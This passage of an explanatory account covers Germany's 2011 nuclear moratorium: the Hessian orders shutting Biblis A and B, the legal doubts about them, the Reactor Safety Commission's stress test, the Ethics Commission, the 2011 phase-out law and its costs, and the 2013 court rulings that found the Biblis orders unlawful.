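The Hessian witnesses said the federation had made its decision before it invited them. Karin Gätcke, who ran Bouffier's office, summed up the states' position as "like it or lump it". The finance minister, Thomas Schäfer, asked what a premier was supposed to infer when the Chancellery summoned him a day after announcing a halt on television. He did not think Hesse still had any discretion over whether to close Biblis.

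The timing supports the Hessian account. Hennenhöfer and Niehaus confirmed that the federal side had not consulted the state supervisors through 14 March, and by Tuesday morning the ministry had fixed the list of reactors, the legal basis and the three-month duration. But Schäfer's conclusion does not follow. A premier who thinks an order unlawful can refuse to issue it without a federal instruction, and the federal government must then either take formal responsibility or give up. Nobody who described the Chancellery meeting remembered a premier raising a fundamental objection.

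The question mattered because of possible damages claims. Hesse's governing parties had discussed this risk on Monday evening, before they knew whether the halt would affect Biblis. They agreed to make clear to the operators at every opportunity that the federation was deciding and Hesse was only implementing its decision. Schäfer's principle was that whoever had made the basic decision should bear the cost.

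Under the law, however, an owner harmed by an unlawful order can claim damages from the state whose authority issued it, regardless of who proposed the order. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explained that the officials must have been at least negligent and the owner must first have challenged the order in court. Experts put the lost profit at around €1 million per reactor per day. Any federal promise to cover the damages would have been an arrangement between the two governments, and RWE would still have had to sue the state. When the committee asked Merkel whether the federation had meant to take only the political responsibility and leave the legal responsibility to the states, she said no, because the two could not be completely separated.

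### The letter of 16 March and the Biblis orders

The federal ministry sent the states its text on 16 March. Hennenhöfer described it as a letter of recommendation that was meant above all to be honest. It was supposed to explain that something terrible had happened, that the cause was still unknown, and that the authorities could not entirely rule out new findings relevant to German plants. He was responding to a suspicion that the safety argument was a pretext. Baden-Württemberg, which had two of the seven reactors, was due to elect a new parliament on 27 March.

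If the letter was as frank as he said, it was a weak model for an order under section 19(3). It gave the authorities' lack of knowledge as the reason for acting, and that applied equally to all 17 reactors. To justify closing a particular plant, a state ministry had to add something about that plant, and Hesse's experts had nothing to add. Finke had recorded on Monday that the accident had produced no new safety findings for Biblis, and on Tuesday morning, before he flew to Berlin with Puttrich, he still held that no shutdown was necessary. He called the review absolutely necessary, but thought it would have happened anyway because supervisors routinely check their own plants when an accident elsewhere exceeds what a plant was designed to withstand.

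On 18 March the Hessian ministry nevertheless issued two orders to RWE Power, the RWE subsidiary that ran the plant. The company had to shut down Biblis A immediately for three months and could not restart Biblis B for three months. During that time the Reactor Safety Commission (RSK), the federal government's expert body, was to examine both units and reassess any remaining risks in the light of Fukushima.

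Biblis B had been off the grid for maintenance since 25 February and was due to restart on 22 May, so the order had no practical effect on it for the first nine weeks. Biblis A was due to begin a long outage on 17 June, a day before the three months ended, so it lost almost exactly the last three months of production RWE had planned before the outage. At €1 million a day, the lost production would come to about €90 million for Biblis A and less than €30 million for Biblis B.

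A German authority normally has to let a company comment before issuing an order against it, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. The Hessian ministry did not properly hear RWE before issuing the orders, and this was one of the reasons the court found them unlawful. RWE had announced on Monday that it would comply with the government's decision, because politics took precedence. That statement to the press about a general plan was not a response to a specific order, though it may have made a hearing look like a formality. The ministry could at least plead urgency for Biblis A, but it could have given RWE several weeks to comment on the Biblis B order without any loss of safety, because that reactor was not running.

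RWE sued on 1 April. According to press reports, EnBW, E.ON and Vattenfall decided not to challenge their orders.

### Precaution, or a change of mind

The government relied on the wider reading of section 19(3), under which a suspicion of danger is enough, and argued that justified uncertainty about possible harm amounted to a suspicion. Supervisors also have some latitude in judging a danger. On 15 March reactor buildings were exploding in Japan, and nobody outside the plant knew precisely why its defences had failed. Waiting for proof would have meant letting the German reactors run in the meantime, and the measure was limited to three months.

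The Bundestag's research services (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) raised detailed doubts on 22 March, four days after the Biblis orders. They said that each plant had to be examined, and that the government did not seem to be claiming a danger based on new facts, since it had considered the older plants safe enough in December. They added that it might be able to rely on new scientific findings instead.

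*Rechtsfragen zum „Atom-Moratorium“ der Bundesregierung* (Schulze 2011) was more critical. It came from the Öko-Institut, which had grown out of the anti-nuclear movement, and Schulze wrote it after the closure law came into force in August. He agreed with the government that suspicion of danger was enough to order the reactors off, but argued that none of the state ministries had established such a suspicion. They would have had to show, for each plant, a reason to doubt that it could control the accidents it was designed to withstand. For example, a general concern about unreliable emergency power supplies would not be enough without a finding that a particular plant's supply was unreliable.

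Schulze had similar doubts about using age as the criterion. The criterion would have been justified if Fukushima had exposed a weakness that the older plants shared and the newer ones lacked, but nobody had identified such a weakness. Krümmel, on the newer side of the cut-off, did not have a good safety record, and neither did Forsmark in Sweden, where part of the emergency power supply had failed in 2006. He thought treating the plants differently without such a reason might breach the constitutional ban on arbitrary treatment. The NRC had been in a stronger position in May 1979, because it could list the design features that made the Babcock and Wilcox reactors more sensitive than others. Röttgen's argument about outdated safety assumptions was plausible for 1970s designs as a group, but his ministry had not yet checked it against any of the seven.

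Schulze's most damaging point concerns the division of powers. The supervisor could act on previously unknown hazards revealed by Fukushima. But if the government now simply found familiar hazards less acceptable, it was moving the threshold of tolerable risk, which requires the legislature or a formal regulation. The Hessian records fit this second case. Finke noted on 14 March that the review was about reassessing the remaining risks, not about new findings at Biblis, and the ministry's state secretary, Mark Weinmeister, told the committee much the same.

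Schulze also argued that a shutdown was unsuitable, because the reactors at Fukushima had not been running when they melted down, and a reactor needs cooling and electricity even when it is off. This argument goes too far, because the three reactors that melted down had been running until the earthquake, less than an hour before the tsunami. Units 4, 5 and 6 were already down for inspection, and none of their cores melted, although the flood also knocked out much of their emergency power. When a reactor has been off for weeks, its crew has far more time to respond if cooling fails. The shutdown did reduce the risk, but shutting down any reactor in any year would do the same, so this cannot be the reason for choosing these seven.

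Section 19(3) allowed only a provisional stop. But on 14 March, before the review had begun and four days before the Biblis orders, Röttgen said he did not expect the reactors to return to the grid.

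## The safety review, the Ethics Commission and the phase-out law of 2011

The German government used the three months of the halt for two inquiries. The Reactor Safety Commission (RSK) examined how much all 17 reactors could withstand, and a newly appointed Ethics Commission considered how Germany could give up nuclear power and how fast. The RSK finished on 16 May and the Ethics Commission on 28 May. By the morning of 30 May, more than two weeks before the shutdown orders expired, the governing coalition had agreed to phase out nuclear power.

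### Sixty days to test 17 reactors

On 17 March the federal environment ministry asked the RSK whether the design limits of German plants were correct and how well the plants would cope with events beyond those limits. In the summary chapter of its report, the RSK wrote that it had not yet examined whether the limits were correct, the question that Röttgen's argument in March had raised. An English translation of the chapter is annexed to the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League's *Recent Events at Fukushima, Japan* (2011), a letter from an American campaign group to the NRC's advisers on reactor safety.

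On 30 March, the RSK (2011) adopted a catalogue of hazards that included accidental and deliberate crashes by airliners and military jets, and the resulting fires and wreckage. The owners then assessed their own plants. The RSK judged their answers with the help of papers from the state supervisors and expert organisations, according to the federal environment ministry, BMUV (2012). It finished its statement 47 days after adopting the catalogue.

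For each hazard the RSK defined a basic level, which a plant met if it complied with its licence and had made all the improvements that supervisors required, and three levels of robustness above it. At Level 3, a plant would almost certainly keep its fuel cool, its chain reaction off and its radioactive material contained even in the extreme events in the catalogue. The RSK was looking for "cliff edges", points at which a slightly worse event suddenly leads to massive fuel damage. An example would be a flood that rises a few centimetres above a doorsill and disables the emergency generators. For aircraft, explosions and other man-made hazards, the RSK used three "degrees of protection" instead of robustness levels.

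Nobody had run such a test on German plants before, and the RSK acknowledged its weaknesses. It had no time to derive the levels from scientific analysis, so it postulated them. It finished some of them after the questionnaires had gone out, so the owners' answers did not always address them. It assumed without checking that every plant met the basic level. It also considered it methodically wrong to add up a plant's results or to let a good result on one hazard make up for a bad one on another, so the review could not rank the reactors by safety. Members of the Bundestag complained in a written question to the government that the test had also not used the results of each plant's regular safety reviews.

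### What the RSK found

The German plants compared well with Fukushima Daiichi. The RSK considered a tsunami like the one there practically impossible in Germany. According to the German Federal Environment Ministry's *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants*, the Japanese plant could not withstand a wave expected about once in 1,000 years, while the German designs took account of earthquakes expected once in 10,000 years and floods expected once in 100,000. Every German plant had more emergency generators than Fukushima Daiichi, at least two of them protected against outside impact, and at least one more supply line from the grid. Mohrbach (2011) had reached a similar conclusion that spring in the nuclear trade journal *atw*.

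The results for more extreme events were mixed. The table gives the levels for the eight reactors that Germany closed and the nine that stayed open. "If proven" means the owner still had to supply evidence.

| Reactor | Flood | Loss of grid and emergency power | Loss of cooling water supply | Crash of a military jet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biblis A and B | 3 | 1 if proven | 1 | 1 if proven |
| Neckarwestheim 1 | 1 or more if proven | 1 if proven | 1 | 1 |
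| Brunsbüttel | 1 or more if proven | 2 | 3 | 1 if proven |
| Philippsburg 1 | 1 or more if proven | 2 | 3 | 1 if proven |
| Isar 1 | 1 | 1 if proven | 1 | 1 |
| Unterweser | Below 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Krümmel | 2 | 1 if proven | 1 | 2 |
| The nine newer reactors | 1 to 3, most subject to proof | 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 |

Biblis A and B, the subject of the lawsuit in Hesse, had the best possible result for floods because of their location and layout. Unterweser was the only plant that could not reach Level 1 based on the documents its owner had submitted. Brunsbüttel and Philippsburg 1 did better than every newer reactor on the loss of cooling water because they had separate emergency systems with their own supply.

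The RSK considered an earthquake margin of about one step on the intensity scale likely, which by a common rule of thumb means roughly twice the ground acceleration. But it had not yet discussed newer hazard curves published by the research centre for geosciences in Potsdam.

The loss of all electricity was the hazard closest to what had happened in Japan. The owners of five reactors still had to prove that they met Level 1, and all five reactors were among the eight that closed. Most owners, including those of newer plants, had not shown how long their batteries could support cooling if the power stayed off for ten hours or more. The RSK recommended that every plant have protected connection points on the outside of its buildings, and mobile generators and pumps stored where a disaster could not destroy them, none of which required a plant to close permanently.

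The RSK found no consistent pattern of results by plant type, age or generation. Owners had fitted the older reactors with additional emergency systems over the years, and some of these systems now scored better than the original equipment of newer plants. This weakened the case for the age criterion used in the March orders.

### Protection against aircraft

For aircraft crashes, the results did follow the plants' age. Degree 1 meant protection against the crash of a Starfighter, a light jet fighter of the 1960s. Degree 2 covered the heavier Phantom and a medium-sized airliner, and Degree 3 also covered a large airliner. All the newer plants and Krümmel had proved that they could withstand the crash of a Phantom, but none of the seven oldest plants had. Of these seven, Unterweser, Isar 1 and Neckarwestheim 1 met Degree 1, while Biblis A and B, Brunsbüttel and Philippsburg 1 still had to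 prove that they did.

This is because regulators did not require special protection against aircraft when the oldest plants were built, and their reactor buildings had reinforced concrete walls about 60 centimetres thick, according to a study for Greenpeace. When Röttgen presented the RSK's report on 17 May, he suggested permanently closing the four reactors without proof of Degree 1, the Italian newspaper Blitz Quotidiano reported. It wrote that they had failed the lowest level of the test, but the RSK had said that the result depended on further evidence.

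The aircraft test was the best technical argument for treating the old reactors differently, because it divided the plants at exactly the line the ministry had drawn in March. But it had serious limits as a reason to keep them shut. Supervisors had known about the thin walls for decades, and Fukushima had nothing to do with aircraft. No plant, old or new, had been shown to survive an airliner crash, the case that had worried the public since the attacks of September 2001. The test also gave no reason to close Krümmel. The RSK and its experts took many more years to study airliner impacts. According to a later RSK statement, the ministry commissioned GRS, Germany's main technical safety organisation, to examine whether representative plants reached Degrees 2 and 3 if falling wreckage and burning fuel damaged them.

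The RSK did not identify a danger at any of the seven reactors, and its 116-page report made no recommendation on closing them permanently, according to *RSK publishes safety review report*, an entry in the chronicle of the Umweltbundesamt, the federal environment agency. A state supervisor could have used the report to demand the missing proof from individual owners, and perhaps to keep the four least protected plants off until the owners supplied it. Permanently closing all eight on the same evidence would have been hard to justify. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League nevertheless told the American advisers that the German exit had "sound legal and technical bases", and attached the RSK's chapter as support.

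### Seventeen people and two views of risk

The Ethics Commission worked from 4 April to 28 May. Its chairs were Klaus Töpfer, a former federal environment minister from Merkel's party, and Matthias Kleiner, an engineer who led the German Research Foundation, the country's main funder of academic research. The other 15 members included the sociologist Ulrich Beck, known for his work on the "risk society", the risk researcher Ortwin Renn, the philosopher Weyma Lübbe, a Catholic cardinal, a Protestant bishop, the head of the energy workers' union and Jürgen Hambrecht of the chemical company BASF. None of the members was a reactor engineer. On 28 April the commission questioned about 30 experts in a day-long hearing broadcast live, according to DW's *Ethical question* (2011).

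The Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply's *Germany's energy transition* (2011) described the commission's task as considering the ethically responsible basis for decisions on energy. A summary of a talk by commission member Reinhard Hüttl, on the American-German Institute's *A Country Full of Energy*, describes the task more narrowly, saying that the government asked the commission to investigate whether a faster exit from nuclear power was feasible. If the second description is more accurate, the government had largely decided to leave nuclear power before the commission met.

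The commission conceded that "the risks of nuclear energy have not changed since Fukushima" but argued that people now saw them differently. The accident had happened in a technologically advanced country, so Germans could no longer believe that one was impossible at home. For weeks nobody could say how it would end or how far the damage would reach. The event that struck the plant also fell outside its design assumptions, which reminded people that the reliability of a risk calculation depends on such assumptions.

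The Ethics Commission's members disagreed about how to judge the risk of a nuclear accident. Engineers usually multiply the size of a harm by its probability. By that measure, an accident that kills 10,000 people and has a one in 100,000 chance of happening each year is equivalent to one that kills a single person every ten years, because both average 0.1 deaths a year. Members who took what the report calls the categorical position rejected this calculation for nuclear power. They argued that the probabilities hold only within the assumed course of an accident, and that the worst consequences have no clear limit in space, time or the number of people affected. Societies make roads and buildings safer by learning from accidents, but these members held that nobody may ask people to live through a meltdown so that others can learn. They concluded that the only responsible choice was to rule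 the accident out by giving up nuclear power.

Members who took the relativising position replied that every source of energy carries risks, so choosing one requires comparing the consequences of all the options over their whole life, including their probability. In their view, the answer could vary by country and over time, and nuclear power might be the right choice where the alternatives were poor. They judged that Germany in 2011 had less risky replacements available and should use them.

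The relativising members conceded that it can be reasonable to weigh one large disaster more heavily than many small accidents with the same average harm. The categorical members conceded that society has to consider the costs of giving up nuclear power. Both groups could then agree on the practical conclusion that the plants should close as soon as less risky sources could replace them in an ecologically, economically and socially acceptable way.

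The agreement depended on what would replace the reactors. If coal replaced them, members who compared risks would have much less reason to support the exit, while those who rejected nuclear power outright would not need to change their minds. The commission wrote that Germany could not simply substitute fossil fuels or buy nuclear power from its neighbours, and that renewable energy compared more favourably with nuclear power than fossil fuels did.

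The commission recommended completing the exit from nuclear power within a decade, or sooner if possible. It proposed that an independent parliamentary representative report every year on when each plant could close. It also recommended that the seven oldest reactors and Krümmel, with 8.5 gigawatts of capacity, stay off permanently, because the halt had shown that Germany could do without them. The others should close in an order based on each plant's remaining risk and its importance to the regional grid.

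### From two reports to one law

The leaders of Merkel's coalition agreed on the nuclear phase-out during the night before the Ethics Commission published its report. Her Christian Democrats and their partners, the Free Democrats, had lost votes in the state elections of 27 March, RTTNews noted, and in Baden-Württemberg the Christian Democrats had lost power after almost six decades to a coalition led by the Greens. The ministry, BMUV, later wrote in its action plan that the government had taken all the results into account and decided to end nuclear power at the earliest possible date.

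The Bundestag's environment committee held a public hearing on the bill on 9 June, recorded in the transcript *Änderung des Atomgesetzes/Energiewende*, and reported on 29 June. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Naturschutz und Reaktorsicherheit* (2011) lists the coalition's bill, a government bill with the same title, and competing bills from the Social Democrats and the Left. The next day the Bundestag passed the 13th Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act by 513 votes to 79, with most of the opposition in favour. The Bundesrat let it pass on 8 July, and it took effect on 6 August.

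The amendment withdrew the extra electricity volumes of December 2010, kept those of 2002 and added fixed closing dates. Under the text in generationengerechtigkeit.info's *Atomausstiegsgesetz* (2013), a plant still lost the right to produce power once it had used up its volume, or on its closing date if that came first.

| Reactors | Last date for producing power |
|---|---|
| Biblis A and B, Neckarwestheim 1, Brunsbüttel, Isar 1, Unterweser, Philippsburg 1, Krümmel | 6 August 2011 |
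| Grafenrheinfeld | 31 December 2015 |
| Gundremmingen B | 31 December 2017 |
| Philippsburg 2 | 31 December 2019 |
| Grohnde, Gundremmingen C, Brokdorf | 31 December 2021 |
| Isar 2, Emsland, Neckarwestheim 2 | 31 December 2022 |

The eight reactors lost the right to produce power but remained under nuclear supervision, since their owners still had to cool the spent fuel and dismantle the plants. The new deadlines also kept the owners from ever using some of their remaining electricity volumes, which became an issue before the Constitutional Court.

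The law adopted the commission's ten-year timetable and its proposal for the eight reactors. But parliament fixed every shutdown date in advance, roughly in order of age, whereas the commission had wanted annual decisions based on risk and regional supply. Fixed dates gave owners and investors certainty, which the commission also valued, but left less flexibility if supplies ran short. The nine remaining reactors received between 33 and 37 years from the start of commercial operation. Krümmel, one of the eight, received 27, while Gundremmingen B, which had also entered service in 1984, could run for six more years. Krümmel had done worse in the RSK's test for loss of power, but its long outage since 2007 probably counted for more.

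### An overtaken review or a choice about risk

Critics of the exit can argue from the order of events that the safety review was meant to fill the three-month moratorium. Röttgen had doubted from the start that the old reactors would return to service. The Ethics Commission began work before the RSK had any results, and the coalition closed eight reactors even though the expert review had found no danger and no general link between a reactor's age and its safety.

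Supporters answer that an expert body can assess how strong a wall is, but parliament must decide whether the country should accept the remaining risk. Parliament had decided for an exit in 2002 and for a long extension in December 2010, both times without waiting for a new finding about safety. The June law also met Schulze's objection to the March orders, because this time the legislature itself lowered the level of tolerable risk. The Bundesverfassungsgericht later accepted that the legislature could react to Fukushima even without new findings on dangers.

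The second reading is more convincing for the decision to leave nuclear power. The Ethics Commission said openly that only the perception of the risk had changed, so parliament did not need to pretend that the RSK had found a change in the risk itself. The critics have a better case on the eight reactors. Parliament could have let them use up the electricity volumes allotted to them in 2002, which in several cases would have taken only months or a couple of years. The RSK's results on aircraft crashes and loss of power gave some reasons against this, but they varied from plant to plant, while the law treated all eight reactors alike. The most important factor was probably that the reactors were already shut down and this had not caused power cuts.

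### Keeping the lights on

The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal grid regulator, reported on the effects of the halt in April, May and August 2011. It found that the halt had turned Germany from an exporter of electricity into a net importer within days. In late May, when maintenance had also stopped several newer plants, only four of the 17 reactors were running, and the grid kept operating. The agency was more worried about winter. On a cold, windless evening the south, which had lost much of its generating capacity, would depend on long transmission lines from the north, and a single failure could overload them. The grid also needed large power stations in the south to keep the voltage stable.

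Parliament therefore allowed the agency to keep one of the eight closed reactors on standby until the end of March 2013. The opposition's written question named Biblis B as a candidate and asked what this "cold reserve" would mean for safety. On 31 August the agency decided that it did not need a reactor, because grid operators could call on older fossil-fuel plants in Germany and Austria. The following February a long cold spell and a shortage of Russian gas strained the southern grid. The operators used these reserves, and there was no blackout. The outcome supports the agency's assessment, but the strain also shows that little margin was left and that the Ethics Commission had been too quick to call the eight reactors surplus on the evidence of one spring.

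Industrial Info, a trade news service, expected the closures to cut the nuclear share of German electricity from about 22 to 16 per cent. Wholesale prices for electricity to be delivered the following year rose by roughly a tenth in the weeks after the halt, and the Swiss industry association, Nuklearforum Schweiz (2011), blamed the moratorium for imports and higher prices. But by 2016 cheap coal and growing wind and solar output had pushed wholesale prices well below their 2011 level, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of the closures from the raw figures.

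### What the exit cost

The best-known estimate of the phase-out's cost comes from *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), by the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict how each power plant responds to demand, fuel prices and the weather. They then ran the model as if the reactors had stayed open and compared the result with what happened. Coal plants and net imports had replaced most of the lost output. The economists estimated the deaths caused by the additional pollution, put a monetary value on those deaths and on the extra carbon dioxide, and arrived at a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from the health effects of burning coal. A 2019 version had estimated about $12 billion a year and some 1,100 additional deaths annually. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha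 concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the exit worthwhile.

One objection is that the cost estimate compares the phase-out with a world in which the reactors stay open, which resembles the law of December 2010. Model calculations for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Social Democrats, treated 2022 as the exit date under the 2002 law and 2038 as the date under the 2010 extension. Measured against the 2002 law, the 13th Amendment changed much less, because some of the oldest reactors had little of their allotted electricity volume left. Part of the estimated cost therefore belongs to the whole policy of leaving nuclear power, and the 2011 law accounts only for the cost of closing reactors earlier than under the 2002 law.

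The climate figure is also open to dispute. The European Union caps the total emissions of its power plants, so if German plants burn more coal, others may have to burn less. The cap does not protect people who live downwind of the coal plants, and the harm to their health makes up the larger part of the cost. Supporters of the exit add that it sped up the growth of renewable energy, an effect the model leaves out. They may be right, but Germany had subsidised wind and solar power heavily since 2000, and nobody can observe how fast they would have grown without the exit.

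The deeper disagreement is over whether to weigh the cost of an accident by its probability, as the study does. The categorical members of the Ethics Commission had refused to do this, so the study's result could not persuade them. The finding about coal is a serious problem for the members who compared risks, because they had supported closing the plants on the understanding that something less dangerous would replace them. The data scientist Hannah Ritchie wrote in 2023, in an article quoted in Wikipedia's *Nuclear power in Germany*, that coal could have supplied 13 per cent of German electricity instead of 31 if the reactors running in 2010 had stayed open. Wind and solar power grew enormously after 2011, and for years they could have displaced coal if they had not also had to make up for the lost nuclear output.

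### The last three reactors

The closing dates held for eleven years. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and cut its gas deliveries, the German government reviewed whether Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2 should run beyond the end of the year. In March its officials advised against a long extension, partly for safety reasons. German plants had to undergo a full safety review every ten years, but the three had skipped the review due at the end of 2019 because the law exempted plants that were about to close. The industry association KernD (2022) replied that Brokdorf and Gundremmingen C had undergone such reviews under the current requirements and that these had revealed no significant defects.

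*Sicherheitsaspekte der Entscheidungsalternativen zum Primärenergiemix nach dem 24. Februar 2022* (Renneberg, 2024) traces the exemption to 2011, when parliament suspended the duty to carry out safety reviews in view of the closing dates. Wolfgang Renneberg, a former head of reactor safety at the environment ministry, wrote it as an expert opinion for a parliamentary committee of inquiry. It made little sense to demand an expensive review of a plant with three years left, but without one it was harder to show in 2022 that the plant could safely continue, and so harder to change its closing date.

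Parliament allowed the three reactors to run until 15 April 2023, and all three shut down that day. The committee of inquiry, which reported early in 2025, came closest to an official reassessment. It investigated whether the government had considered an extension with an open mind in 2022, but it did not examine the 2011 law. Its members split largely along party lines. Meanwhile, the owners continued to dismantle the plants, and in October 2025 RWE blew up the two cooling towers at Gundremmingen.

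## The court rulings on the Biblis orders and the claims for damages

RWE's subsidiary RWE Power obeyed the Hessian orders and took Biblis A off the grid at 22:21 on 18 March 2011. On 1 April it asked the Hessian Higher Administrative Court in Kassel to annul the orders for both Biblis reactors. Under German law such a lawsuit normally has suspensive effect, which blocks an administrative order until the court decides. RWE was therefore free to restart Biblis A from that day, and the ministry that had ordered the shutdown acknowledged this in writing the same day.

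Guntram Finke, Hesse's head of nuclear supervision, told the committee of inquiry that RWE could have kept the reactor running by going to court at once, and that a two-line claim would have been enough. Shortly before the orders went out, he had asked the plant's manager whether the company would do so. The manager answered that RWE had no such plans.

### Why Hesse did not order immediate enforcement

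An authority can remove the suspensive effect by ordering immediate enforcement, but it must show a particular public interest in doing so. The orders of 18 March did not require immediate enforcement. According to the Hessischer Landtag, department heads from the federal and state ministries agreed on 24 March to order it only if an owner sued, and the federal ministry promised to help justify it.

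On 31 March, Gerald Hennenhöfer, head of reactor safety at the federal ministry, wrote that the authorities could not completely rule out harm on the basis of present knowledge. He considered the probability low, but the possible damage so extreme that the public interest required removing the risk while the review lasted. He added that the older plants had been licensed under the design requirements of their time, and that in December 2010 parliament had obliged owners to take precautions beyond the earlier rules.

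When RWE sued the next day, an official in Hesse copied these reasons almost word for word into a draft order for immediate enforcement, but the ministry never issued it. Hennenhöfer had phoned Finke to suggest waiting until RWE prepared to start the reactor. Norbert Röttgen, the federal environment minister, thought RWE's conduct was politically significant and wanted the company to state its intentions first. Hesse therefore told RWE to report any decision to restart before it began heating the reactor's cooling water, and announced that it would order immediate enforcement if the company tried to run the plant before the review ended.

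The authority had a respectable legal reason not to order immediate enforcement, since the reactor was already off. But this was hard to reconcile with the claim of danger, because for eleven weeks only RWE's own restraint kept Biblis A off the grid. On the day it sued, RWE said in a press statement that if the authority did not order immediate enforcement, the company would have to assume that the government saw no danger.

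### Why RWE left Biblis A off

That statement was RWE's second of the day. A few hours earlier it had said that it was making no preparations to restart, and then it withdrew the remark. *Spiegel*, whose reports are in the inquiry's files, attributed the reversal to the company's fear that shareholders could sue the board for giving up about €1 million a day to obey an order without legal basis. With an order for immediate enforcement, the board could have told them that it had no choice. *Spiegel* thought Hesse was refusing to issue one because the state would be fully liable if the order then failed in court.

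Jürgen Großmann, RWE's chief executive at the time, gave the committee no clear explanation. He said that RWE had always wanted to run Biblis A and had large electricity allowances left for it, but he declined to say why the company had not done so once its suit made this possible. He described the mood of those weeks, with people trying to get onto the site and others projecting slogans onto a cooling tower from across the Rhine. He also said that a reactor earns nothing until it has run steadily for days or weeks, so it made no commercial sense to start one that the authorities would soon stop again.

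RWE kept open the possibility of restarting Biblis A, but both the company and the ministry were waiting. A Hessian memo of 11 May recorded that the reactor could start at short notice and without official consent. RWE had not begun the work that usually precedes an overhaul, but it had also suspended most of its safety upgrades on 18 March and was making no move to restart.

### The letters of June 2011

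The orders were due to expire on 18 June. On 6 June the cabinet had approved a bill to close the reactors permanently, but the law did not take effect until 6 August. This left seven weeks in which no order or statute prohibited the seven reactors from running. Röttgen had announced on 30 May that they would stay off, but he told the committee in 2015 that their owners would probably have been allowed to restart them during those weeks.

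Finke had foreseen the gap. On 20 May he asked the federal ministry whether the halt should continue and what Hesse should do about the report of the Reactor Safety Commission (RSK). Hesse's lawyer, Siegfried de Witt, thought the report had found neither a danger nor a suspicion of danger, even at the older plants. Finke received no answer for more than three weeks. On 9 June Lucia Puttrich, the Hessian environment minister, wrote to Röttgen herself. She asked for instructions and said she expected the federal government to cover any damages RWE might win.

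On 6 June, Großmann wrote directly to Volker Bouffier, the premier of Hesse. He wrote that the day on which RWE could restart Biblis B was approaching, and that Ronald Pofalla, the head of Angela Merkel's office, had promised him written notice that Bouffier would prevent the restart. He asked when he could expect the letter. Biblis A was not at issue because its long overhaul began on 18 June. Pofalla denied to the committee that he had promised anything and said that such a promise would have been outside his powers.

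Bouffier replied on 13 June that he assumed RWE would not use its right to restart Biblis B, in view of its future cooperation with the Hessian authorities. If RWE did consider a restart, he wrote, the state's nuclear supervisors would act against it, "also on behalf of" the federal environment ministry. In the first draft, the state was to act in agreement with that ministry, but his office changed the wording. Bouffier told the committee that he had wanted to make clear who was in charge.

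Two days later the federal ministry's answer to Finke reached Wiesbaden. Hennenhöfer wrote that the power to decide had always lain with Hesse, and that Hesse had to evaluate the RSK's report. He added that the federation had issued no instruction because the two sides agreed and none was needed. The premier had therefore threatened RWE in the name of a ministry that denied responsibility. Röttgen told the committee that he had agreed nothing of the sort with Hesse and would have intervened if he had seen the premier's letter, although Puttrich's office had sent it to his office on 15 June.

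Bouffier's letter had no legal force. A premier does not supervise reactors and cannot issue an order to an operator. Bouffier also conceded in the letter that RWE had the right to restart, and he and his head of office called it a purely political reply. Großmann nevertheless said that the letter had given him "legal certainty", and that he had wanted something in writing to protect the company against its own shareholders.

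In January 2015 the television programme *Monitor* took up the suspicion that the three men had arranged the exchange so that RWE could claim damages more easily. All three denied it. There was some reason for the suspicion, because an owner who blames the state for lost production has to explain why he did not produce when he was free to, and a written threat helps with that. But the letter could have helped RWE only a little, because it concerned only the time after 18 June and only Biblis B, which could not have run anyway. RWE had extended that reactor's overhaul to 15 June, a faulty seal then disabled a cooling pump, and approvals were missing. On 16 June RWE announced that it would not restart the reactor, partly out of respect for the politicians' wishes. The ministry did not declare the overhaul complete until 26 January 2012.

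### The judgments of 27 February 2013

The orders could no longer be annulled once they had expired, so RWE asked the court to declare that they had been unlawful. German courts do this only for a plaintiff with a continuing interest in such a declaration. In interim judgments of 4 July 2012, the court in Kassel accepted that RWE had this interest because it seriously intended to sue for damages and such a claim was not obviously hopeless.

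On 27 February 2013 the Higher Administrative Court of Hesse ruled for RWE in both cases, 6 C 824/11.T for Biblis A and 6 C 825/11.T for Biblis B. World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful* described the state ministry as having enforced a decree by Merkel. Hesse saw it that way too, but the state was the defendant because its ministry had signed the orders. The court found the orders unlawful on two grounds, one procedural and one substantive, each sufficient on its own.

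Wieland (2014) explains in *Verfassungsfragen der Energiewende* that section 28 of the Hessian Administrative Procedure Act required the ministry to hear RWE first. The ministry had not properly done so, and relied on an exception that allows an authority to dispense with the hearing. De Witt also argued that RWE had in effect been heard, since it had publicly announced that it would comply. These two defences are in tension, and the second is mistaken because RWE's willingness to comply did not show whether it thought it should have to.

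German law lets an authority hold a missed hearing while the lawsuit is running, and RWE had raised the point in its claim. Hesse's officials discussed doing so and decided against it. Finke said that they were confident of winning on this point and had always worried more about the substance. De Witt's reason was that an authority holding a late hearing must be honestly prepared to change its decision, and nobody expected the federal ministry to change its mind. Günther Veit, one of Finke's officials, also thought it disproportionate to reopen a decision that he believed the federal government had taken. A sham hearing would have been worthless, but De Witt's and Veit's reasons also imply that the authority no longer regarded the decision as its own.

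The judges held that the conditions of section 19(3) had not been met. Biblis had kept to its licence, so only danger could justify the orders. The ministry argued that the authorities had well-founded uncertainty and could not completely exclude harm. This was a claim of suspected danger, the weakest kind, and the ministry had nothing specific to Biblis to support it. Finke conceded to the committee that his department could not justify the order on its merits, and so certainly could not justify its urgency.

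The suspicion put forward for Biblis fell short because the authority's ignorance of what had happened in Japan applied just as much to the nine reactors that stayed in operation, and nobody had connected it with a weakness at Biblis. The judgment does not bar supervisors from acting on suspicion. They need not prove that a weakness would cause an accident, but they must be able to say what weakness they suspect.

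The court found that Hesse had not properly exercised the discretion that section 19(3) gives the supervisor. The state's political defence was that the federal government had decided everything. This hurt its legal case, because officials who believe they have no choice do not weigh the options. The federal government had issued no formal instruction, so the decision was still Hesse's, although nobody in the state government thought they were making it.

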